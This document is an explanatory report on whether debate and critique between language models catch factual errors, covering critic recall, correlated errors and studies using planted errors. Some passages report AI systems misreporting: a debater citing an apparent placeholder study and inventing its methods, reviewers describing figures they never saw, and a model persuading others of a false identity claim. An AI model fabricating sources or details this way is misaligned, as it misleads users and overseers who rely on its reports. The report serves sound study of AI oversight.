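# Whether debate between AI models detects factual errors

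## What debate between models is, and what counts as a factual error

In a debate between AI models, two or more language models read and answer one another's statements before a person or a program settles on a final answer. Researchers study debate because people increasingly ask models questions whose answers they cannot check, and a second model that argues against the first may reveal what a human reader would miss. They also study it because models state false things fluently, and a second reading may catch some of these errors. Debate corrects a false statement only if another model notices it, objects, and gets the objection accepted.

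Companies already use one model to check another. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced that one model drafts reports in Researcher, the company's report-writing agent, and a second reviews and revises them. A Microsoft help page names GPT as the writer and Claude as the reviewer. UK business leaders do something similar by hand, according to a survey reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026).

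### Three arrangements

In competitive debate, two models defend opposing answers and each tries to convince a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for the people supervising them. In this zero-sum game, both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess.

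The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For factual errors, much depends on whether the judge can check the last statement the debate reaches. Irving and colleagues also describe a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. The challenger keeps pointing to the half of the range where the count is false until one number remains, which the judge can test by calculation. A passport office's processing time can't be calculated, so the judge has to know it, look it up or take a debater's word for it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open whether truth keeps its advantage outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements".

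In consensus-seeking debate, models try to agree on an answer, without a judge or opposing sides. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first version May 2023) describes a method in which several copies of one model first answered a question separately. The researchers then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response. They repeated this over several rounds and took the majority answer if the copies still disagreed. Most of their runs used three copies of ChatGPT-3.5 and two rounds.

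One example from Du and colleagues is a puzzle about a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model put the total at 225 gems and another at 595. After reading the other answer, the first copy changed its own to 560 and, a round later, to 595, which is correct. Everything it needed to find its mistake was in the question. A model usually has to recall a date or a name from training, because it cannot be worked out from the question. Du and colleagues reported gains on factual tasks as well as on arithmetic, but the gem puzzle cannot show how the factual gains came about.

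The simplest arrangement is one-way criticism, in which a critic reads a question and an answer and lists the faults it finds, with no reply required. This is the first step of a debate, and running it alone tests whether critics notice errors at all. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". It also gives a reason to doubt that models can criticise themselves: a model that had detected a flaw in its answer would presumably not have produced it.

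Two OpenAI studies trained models to point out faults in answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained critics mainly on summaries of short texts, and people who had the critics' help found about 50% more faults than people working alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a GPT-4-based critic on computer code. This critic quotes a passage from the answer and comments on what is wrong with it.

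### Four kinds of fault

A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not the argument around it is sound. For example, the sentence "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, so it was not available in the First World War" contains a factual error because Alexander Fleming made the discovery in 1928.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as valid when true premises would make the conclusion certain, and as sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The penicillin argument leaves two premises unstated: the war ended in 1918, and nobody can use a drug before its discovery. With these added, a discovery in 1938 would guarantee the conclusion just as one in 1928 does, so the argument is valid. It is unsound because the date is wrong, but its conclusion is true. Two debaters can therefore agree on the conclusion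 without ever discussing the date, and an experimenter who scores only final answers would mark the answer correct.

A source error is a statement that a supplied document contradicts or does not support. If the user gives the model an article with the date 1928, then "1938" is both a source error and a factual error. A statement can also be one without being the other. If the article describes Fleming's laboratory but gives no date, "1928" is a source error even though it is true. If the article has a misprint and reads 1938, a summary that repeats the misprint contains a factual error but not a source error.

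Test sets for "hallucination", the usual name for a model's inventions, differ in where they draw this line. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines two labels. Under the faithfulness label, an answer fails if it makes any claim the reference does not support. Under the factual label, it fails if a claim contradicts the reference, or if it makes a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that human annotators judge untrue. The factual label still assumes the reference is correct, so a correct "1928" would count as an error if the misprinted article were the reference. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and factuality as agreement with established knowledge. By these definitions, a model that repeats a mistake common in its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. A critic that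 scores well on one of these test sets may therefore not score well on another.

A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before. For example, "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, so he discovered it in London" contains a reasoning error even though both claims are true, because the year of the discovery does not imply where it happened.

A framing objection is a complaint about emphasis, scope, wording or how an answer interprets the question. Someone might object that the penicillin sentence credits Fleming alone and leaves out Howard Florey's team at Oxford, or that "available" is vague. Such complaints can be fair and useful, but they don't correct the wrong year. The example critique that Saunders and colleagues print is a framing objection, a request that a summary which had placed a story in a medieval kingdom mention that the setting was a video game. A raw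 count of accepted objections includes both framing objections and factual corrections, so it gives little idea of how well a critic checks facts.

### Where an objection can strike

Argumentation theory, the study of how people support and challenge claims, sorts objections by the part of the argument they attack. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, distinguishes attacks on a premise, on the step from premise to conclusion, and on the conclusion itself. In his example, a listener concludes that lower taxes raise productivity because a professor of economics says so. A critic could attack the premise by denying that the professor said it. The critic could attack the step by pointing out that the professor has political ambitions, which is a reason not to trust this expert on this subject. The critic could also attack the conclusion by citing figures showing that productivity fell.

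In Prakken's framework, a critic can attack an inference step or its conclusion only if the step is defeasible, meaning that it normally holds but allows exceptions. Trusting an expert is a defeasible step. The step in the penicillin sentence allows no exceptions, so a critic can attack only a premise. A critic that looks for bad logic or a wrong conclusion will find neither and have no reason to object.

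A factual objection usually disputes a premise, but it can also dispute a conclusion, because a false statement can itself be the conclusion of a smaller argument. Suppose a model writes that a textbook gives 1938 and that the discovery therefore dates from 1938. The objection "it was 1928" disputes the conclusion, while "that textbook is full of misprints" disputes the step from the textbook's date to the actual date.

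The kind of attack also affects what an objection needs to succeed. In Prakken's account, an attack on a step succeeds without any weighing of the two sides, because it names an exception to the rule that step uses. An attack on a premise or a conclusion succeeds only if the argument under attack is not stronger, and one possible measure of strength is the reliability of each side's sources. This is a problem for factual objections such as "it was 1928" against "it was 1938", where both sides make bare assertions and a judge without a source can go only by how reliable each debater seems.

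Some current debate systems build in distinctions of this sort. In Giovannelli and Kent's *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which draws on the framework that Prakken describes, each model gives its claims a strength between 0 and 1. No claim can be stronger than the weakest statement it depends on. If a critic lowered the strength of "1938" to 0.1, the true conclusion about the war would fall to 0.1 or below until the model corrected the date or found other support. Giovannelli and Kent do not recommend debate for questions like this one, which have a known right answer. They argue that its real value lies in questions where better reasoning could defeat any position.

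### From an error to its correction

Debate catches a factual error only if a critic recognises the error and raises it, and the author or the judge accepts the objection. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on separate tasks similar to these steps: deciding whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique that states the flaw, deciding whether a critique is valid and helpful, and using the critique to rewrite the answer. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the next. Their measurements suggested that even large models in 2022 had relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques.

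The losses multiply. In an invented example, an answer contains 100 factual errors. The critic is able to recognise 60 of them. It raises half of those, 30, and the author accepts 80% of the objections, so the debate catches 24 errors:

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24

Of the 76 errors that survive, the critic could not recognise 40, recognised but did not mention 30, and mentioned 6 that the author did not correct. If the author corrected every error the critic mentioned, the number corrected would rise only from 24 to 30. If the critic mentioned every error it recognised, the number would double to 48. Improving both steps could not raise it above 60, because the critic would still miss the 40 errors it cannot recognise.

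Adding a second critic could raise that ceiling. If it also recognised 60 of the 100 errors, and its misses were independent of the first critic's, only 16 errors would escape both. But models tend to have correlated errors, meaning they are wrong on the same items and often in the same way. In the worst case, the second critic misses exactly the 40 errors that the first missed.

Debate can also remove true statements, when a critic attacks one and the author drops it. Suppose the same invented answer contains 900 true statements, and the critic wrongly attacks 45 and the author drops 9 of those. The debate has caught 24 errors and removed 9 true statements. Deleting a disputed date removes a fact if the date was right, and even if it was wrong, the answer still lacks the correct date. Deleting errors can therefore make an answer more accurate just by shortening it.

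### Measuring a checker

Two measures keep these outcomes apart. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its objections that point to real errors. The critic in the example made 75 objections, 30 of them correct, so its precision is 30/75, or 40%, and its recall is 30/100, or 30%. (These figures describe the critic alone. After the author's decisions, recall falls to 24%, and 24 of the 33 accepted objections are correct, or 73%.)

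An F-score combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 the two count equally, and the result is F1. With β = 2 recall weighs more heavily, and the result is F2, which suits a checker whose misses cost more than its false alarms. For the critic above, F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.34. The choice of score can decide which checker looks better, as a comparison with a second invented critic, one that objects far more often, makes plain:

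| Invented critic | Objections | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 75 | 30 | 40% | 30% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Talkative | 300 | 60 | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Real critics face the same trade-off. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. To make this trade-off adjustable, they used a program that generated many candidate critiques for each answer and chose among them by a quality score plus a bonus for every passage criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

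A critic's precision also depends on how many of the statements it reads are false. The cautious critic objects to 5% of true statements. On a test set with 100 false statements and 100 true ones, it makes 30 correct objections and 5 mistaken ones, for a precision of 86%. Its precision was only 40% when true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one. Many experiments use balanced sets, so their precision figures will be higher than the same critic would achieve on ordinary prose, where most statements are true.

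Computing recall requires knowing every error in the text, so researchers often plant errors. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to check that an existing critic missed each one at least some of the time. These bugs were harder for people to spot, and on average more severe, than bugs the models had made unprompted, so a critic's recall on planted bugs may differ from its recall on the models' own.

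## Whether a second model can recognise a false statement

A model can check another model's arithmetic by redoing it. In the gem puzzle from Du and colleagues' experiments, any copy of the model could repeat the calculation and see which total was right. A critic has no calculation to repeat when it reads "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938", so it has grounds to object only if it learned in training that the year was 1928, or something else that makes 1938 look wrong. Two models can debate the date at length without producing any evidence about it.

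Some wrong dates are easier to catch because they conflict with other statements in the text. If the same text mentions that Fleming published his finding in 1929, a critic can reject a later discovery date without knowing anything about penicillin. False statements are harder to detect when nothing else in the text is relevant to them.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) includes an experiment on the extreme case, where a model cannot work out the true answer from knowledge or reasoning. The researchers invented operational records, such as the dispatch state of a warehouse, and chose the true value of each at random from two possibilities. A model read three reports from other assistants, with a warning that they might be out of date or wrong, and had to give the value without seeing the record. For a verified answer, a program read the record and wrote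 the value in directly.

### Knowing enough to object

A critic can sometimes recognise a fact that it could not have produced. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to accept the true cure and reject a false one. The models learned to check the answer before they learned to supply it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to supply the answer collapsed, while the ability to check it declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

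A second model may catch an error that it would have made itself, but this depends largely on how plausible the error is. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London", and false statements in fluent model-written text tend to be plausible, like "London".

A model can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played theirs). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not retrieve 25–33% of them without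 thinking, which means writing intermediate text before the answer. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not retrieve directly.

Argument cannot give a model a fact that its training left out, but it may help the model recall one it has stored. Calderon and colleagues also found that models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but recognised the right answer equally well for both when it was among several options. An objection that names the right year might help in the same way, though the experiment did not involve debate. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the storage figures are probably lower for more obscure material.

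### A test with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it matters which model does the checking. The 30 texts, all in Korean, were ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each, one of every type in the table below, for a total of 150. The prompt told the checking model to check five things, beginning with whether "numbers, names, and technical claims" were correct, so the results do not show what it would raise without such instructions.

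Song ran ten set-ups with 90 review sessions each. In four, Claude Opus 4.6 checked its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In the other six, the critic was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each tested with and without the prompt that had produced the text. Song excluded 14 failed calls and a run of 30 sessions whose records may not have been raw model output. The table gives the average share of planted errors that a single review found.

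| Type of planted error | Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Missing context | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Recoverability gap | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

All four critics found factual errors more often than any other type, but GPT-5.4 still missed 42% of them and a fresh session of Claude missed 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, did worse on facts than the model that had written the text, so a different model is not always a better fact-checker. Song did not test whether the differences within each error type were statistically significant. Across all types, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3% and the fresh Claude session had 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

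A fresh session of Claude caught 48% of the errors, even though Claude had planted them itself and recorded the correct answer beside each one. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain the errors it missed. When a model makes an error unprompted, it may have the fact wrong, and a second session of the same model may well have it wrong too. A fresh session would probably catch fewer than 48% of those errors, and a different model might have a larger advantage than this experiment shows.

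### What the second critic added

Critics of similar ability can still find different errors. In the first run, the fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, with the same prompt, found 64. They had 35 in common, so GPT-5.4 contributed 29 that Claude had missed:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

Together they found 56.7% of the errors. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7%, and the difference is larger than chance would readily explain.

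If the two critics' misses had been independent, they would have done better still. GPT-5.4 found 64/150 of all the errors, so under independence it would also have found 64/150 of the 56 that Claude found, or about 24:

56 + 64 − (56 × 64 / 150) ≈ 96

The two critics missed 65 of the same errors, 11 more than the total of about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

Shared gaps in knowledge are only one possible reason that critics' results overlap. The table shows that some errors are harder than others for every critic, and any mix of easy and hard errors makes results overlap even if the critics have nothing in common. For factual errors alone, the table gives a detection rate of 48% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5.4. At least one of them would catch about 78% of these errors if their results were independent, but only 58% if GPT-5.4 caught everything that Claude caught.

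It is less clear whether the gain came from using a different model or simply a better one. On the 29 texts without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The overlap between sessions gives some evidence that using a different model helped. When both sessions used the same model, 52–62% of the errors found by either were found by both, compared with 37–46% when Claude was paired with a different model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

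Claude also found more errors in the first run (56) than in the other two (37 and 29). Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from early-2024 models, adding a different model raised the detection rate for faulty answers by only 0.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

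The measurement also has weaknesses. Song, the only author, annotated the errors alone. A program matched objections to planted errors, and it could count an objection as a match if it pointed to the right line without identifying the mistake. The program also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song did not check the program's decisions by hand.

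In a smaller test on news, Claude analysed the claims in 12 articles that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. Critics then looked for 43 errors drawn from PolitiFact's analyses. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 33 of the errors and Claude found 24. Together they found 37, close to the 39 expected if their misses were independent. Twelve articles are too few to conclude that models share fewer blind spots on news. Precision was low, with at most 15.5% of any critic's objections matching a listed error.

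### False alarms from missing or outdated knowledge

A critic can mistake a gap in its own knowledge for an error in the text. In the main experiment, critics from other developers made 1,995 objections that matched no planted error, though some may have been correct. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 to the critic's own training, and 136 of those claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. These counts are rough because Song classified the objections by keyword and did not validate the results.

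A model cannot use its training data to distinguish a tool released after that data ends from an invented one, because neither appears in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of false alarms of this kind, up to 13% of its unmatched objections. GPT-5.4, a later model, had 8–9%, which fits this explanation, although it was also the more capable critic. If the author insists that the tool exists and the critic insists that it does not, the debate contains only two unsupported assertions, as with Fleming's date.

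Outdated knowledge can also make a critic too lenient. In a further experiment, Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when checking statements they often accepted both the new answer and the old one, because the training text did not state that the old one no longer held. Real texts seldom include this information either. A critic may therefore accept a statement that stopped being true years ago, as well as reject a true one because it is too recent.

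### Correlated errors

The independence calculation used one pair of critics. Larger studies have used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to check whether two models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

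If two debaters give the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to argue over. If they give different wrong answers, they will argue, but the winning answer will still be wrong unless the argument leads one of them to the right one.

On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Accuracy mattered more there than whether the models had the same developer, but on the HuggingFace leaderboard a shared developer mattered more.

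Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, which makes them look alike. The measure compares observed agreement with this chance level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

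A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. κ was higher among more accurate models.

One study asked nine models to mark written answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge, as a critic does when it checks a fact without a source. These judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored lower on multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%).

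Work on newer models supports the same conclusion. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their answers together, after correcting for how often each character occurs. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance as in the formula above, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the agreement beyond chance, but would not eliminate it. The result is a correlation, and several of the benchmarks test mathematics or reasoning more than knowledge.

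Whether two models come from the same provider is a poor guide to how different they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that having a model from another family check an answer often helped more than having a model check its own, which helped little.

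In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which chance might explain. The models usually repeated their shared wrong answers when asked again, so a critic that checked for inconsistent answers would have missed many of them.

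Some of this agreement comes from preferences for certain answer letters rather than shared beliefs about facts. In Ding's tests, the GPT-4.1 models avoided option D whatever it contained. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, across 24 models, the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain letters, though it depended mainly on one small model. Debaters writing prose don't choose between letters, so multiple-choice figures probably overstate how many false beliefs they share, though it is unknown by how much.

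*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested legal knowledge, which is close to factual recall. It put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

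On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. With four options, 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75<sup>15</sup>), so the result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. A model that guesses correctly also has no grounds for defending its answer in a debate.

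### Errors that no debater will see

A second model can help when it has a fact that the first lacks or cannot retrieve, but not when every debater has the same thing wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. On 172 questions, all four gave the same answer and it contradicted the reference data. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong 49% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, to produce that many unanimous errors. A debate among the four on any of those 172 questions would have started in agreement and probably ended in agreement.

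Different models also make up some of the same things. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of the errors involving non-existent modules appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. The study suggests incomplete training data as a likely cause. A second model could therefore confirm that a made-up module exists, which is the opposite error to the false alarms in Song's experiment.

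The wording of a question can bias all the debaters in the same direction. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that leading wording changed how accurately models answered factual questions. One of their example questions is which health risks the flavouring MSG has been scientifically proven to cause, which presupposes that there are some. Debaters normally receive the same question, and therefore the same presupposition. Kim and Torr warn that similar models may then reinforce one another's mistake.

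Other facts are too recent for the models to have learned. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test depended on a 2024 constitutional ruling, which Manrique and colleagues believe came too late for the models' training data. Only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Newer models will know that ruling but not the ones issued after their own training.

Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to check values, some correct and some altered. The models could do neither for the events that were written about least. For events with more coverage, they could check a value but not supply it, and with still more coverage they could do both. Prices reached that last stage earliest, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

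## What critics choose to attack

A critic may recognise a false date but not mention it. Song's prompt told critics to check numbers, names and technical claims, which left them little choice about what to criticise. In most debates the models choose their own targets, and they may criticise an answer's logic or its interpretation of the question rather than its facts.

A direct test of this claim would sort the objections from a large number of debates into those about facts, sources, reasoning and framing, and compare them with a list of the errors the critics could have raised. Nobody seems to have published such a count. *The Confident Liar* (2026) notes that most earlier work on debate scored only the final answers, not the arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) adds that researchers have left much of the interaction between debating models unmeasured. The available evidence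 comes from a few transcripts, counts that use other categories, and tasks that only resemble debate.

### What debaters argued about

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) had four models debate 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The models ranged in size from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, to Mistral Large, with 675 billion. Each model answered a question, criticised the other three models' answers and revised its own, over four rounds. The critics' instructions mentioned mistakes of both fact and reasoning. Pecher then read the debates on ten randomly chosen questions.

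One of the ten questions required the debaters to recall the exact words that the Queen speaks to her mirror in Disney's 1937 film of Snow White. They did not address each other's points and could not agree. Pecher found that questions of this kind, which gave the debaters nothing to reason about, were by far the hardest for the group.

Another question was what happens to a carp that swims up the waterfall on the Yellow River. In Chinese legend it turns into a dragon, so the right answer depends on whether the question is about legend or biology. When the models could not agree, they shifted from arguing about the facts to arguing about what the question meant and what the test was meant to measure. This led many of the models that had started with a wrong answer to switch to the intended one.

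Critics also criticized correct answers. When asked what happens to swallowed chewing gum, Nemotron Nano 3 answered from the start that the gum passes through the body. Four rounds later, it gave the same answer with added warnings about rare blockages and about how to word safety advice. Pecher's prompt required critics to say what was wrong with an answer rather than whether they agreed with it, so they had to produce a complaint even when the answer was correct. Many such complaints are likely to concern emphasis or scope, because a correct answer has no false statement to correct.

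In the oddest case, which occurred a few times, Qwen3 Coder gradually persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was also a Qwen3 Coder model. Any of the models could have refuted this source error without relying on recall, because the debate log plainly showed otherwise.

Pecher also tallied the 480 criticisms in the ten debates (four models, ten questions, four rounds and three critics for each answer). The table shows how often the revised answer was correct after valid and invalid criticism.

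| | Answer then correct | Answer then incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticism | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Invalid criticism | 22.5% | 20.2% |

The answer was correct after 90% of valid criticisms and 53% of invalid ones. A criticism counted as valid if it supported the right answer, even with an invented fact, so one that corrected a false detail while defending the wrong answer counted as invalid. Pecher adopted this rule to avoid judging half-truths. The pattern also has a simpler explanation than persuasion. On an easy question, most of the models are right from the beginning, so valid criticism and correct answers will occur together even if the criticism changes no answers.

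Counts of attacks by type exist for one debate system, built by Giovannelli and Kent. It requires every challenger to declare whether it is attacking a premise, an inference step or a conclusion, the three targets Prakken distinguishes. In their main experiment, two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debated whether free will exists, one as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural. A third copy judged the exchanges on logic, ethics or both. The table gives the average number of attacks each debater made in a five-round debate, with a range where the two debaters differed.

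| Judge scored | Premises | Inference steps | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 15.8–16.3 | 7.8–8.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Logic and ethics | 14.2–14.5 | 9.0–9.5 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Ethics only | 15.1–15.5 | 7.9–8.3 | 0.7–1.4 |

Premises drew 58–65% of the attacks. This may not contradict the claim that critics prefer to attack reasoning, because the system's list of ten ways to attack a premise is broad. A challenger can object that a definition is too wide, that a claim makes no testable prediction, that the other side is too confident, or that its position would harm someone. Only disputing an assumption or a piece of evidence comes close to a factual objection. The system classes contrary evidence and counterexamples as attacks on a conclusion, which each debater made only about once per debate. The challengers also labelled their own attacks, and the question of free will has no answer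 key to check them against.

The exchanges that Giovannelli and Kent print are more informative than the totals. In one, the supernaturalist cites a study that found that certain brain signals before a decision are random noise. The empiricist accepts the finding but objects that noise in the brain does not make a choice undetermined. In another, the supernaturalist accepts that brain scans can predict decisions but objects that prediction is not causation. Both objections are good, and both concern the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

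Another exchange shows the risk in this habit. The empiricist cited "Doe et al. (2024)", a name that looks like a placeholder, for the finding that recordings from inside the brain predict decisions with more than 90% accuracy. The challenger asked how the study had distinguished measurement noise from true randomness, but not whether the study existed. The empiricist supplied details of the study's methods, and the judge declared the exchange unresolved. Giovannelli and Kent chose these excerpts to illustrate how the judge works, so the excerpts don't show how often debaters fail to question a doubtful source.

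*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured the course of debates in more detail than most studies, but did not record what the models objected to. It measured how far models changed their positions, whether they moved towards one another, how evenly they shared influence and how gradually they reached agreement. The models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, debated 100 exam questions. When most of them began with a wrong answer, debates that scored well on these measures recovered the right one in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for debates that scored badly. These recoveries could have come from corrected facts, corrected reasoning or both.

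### What AI reviewers criticise in scientific papers

Researchers have studied AI reviews of scientific papers on a much larger scale. Like a critic in a debate, an AI reviewer reads a long text and decides what to criticise. But nobody replies to the review, and the reviewer also has to list strengths and give a score, which leaves less effort for finding errors.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) collected 9,900 reviews of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers were two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left the contradicting evidence in place, so that a careful reader could detect every error. A review counted as detecting an error only if it identified both where the error was and what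 was wrong.

When given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The table shows how often they found each of three types of error when they received only the text of the paper.

| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 28% | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

A sentence that calls a result significant but gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05, makes an invalid statistical claim. A reviewer can see this from the sentence alone, but to catch a wrong number in the abstract, it has to compare the abstract with a table several pages later. Pixtral-Large did better than Qwen on both kinds of error, but it had also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews had found. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92% of them.

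A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims raised detection to 22.2%, so the models still missed most of the errors. The instruction told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and statements about figures with the figures themselves. These comparisons would expose many of the planted errors, and a vaguer request to be careful might have helped less. In half of the reviews they wrote from text alone, the models also described figures they had never received.

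All of these errors conflicted with something else in the paper, so reviewers could find them without outside knowledge. The study therefore shows that reviewers pass over many false statements they could have checked, but not how often they challenge false statements about the world.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorted by topic the weaknesses that 12 models and the official human reviewers listed for 898 conference papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the humans did, by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Several models criticized papers for lacking the detail needed to repeat the work more often than the humans did, by up to 13 points.

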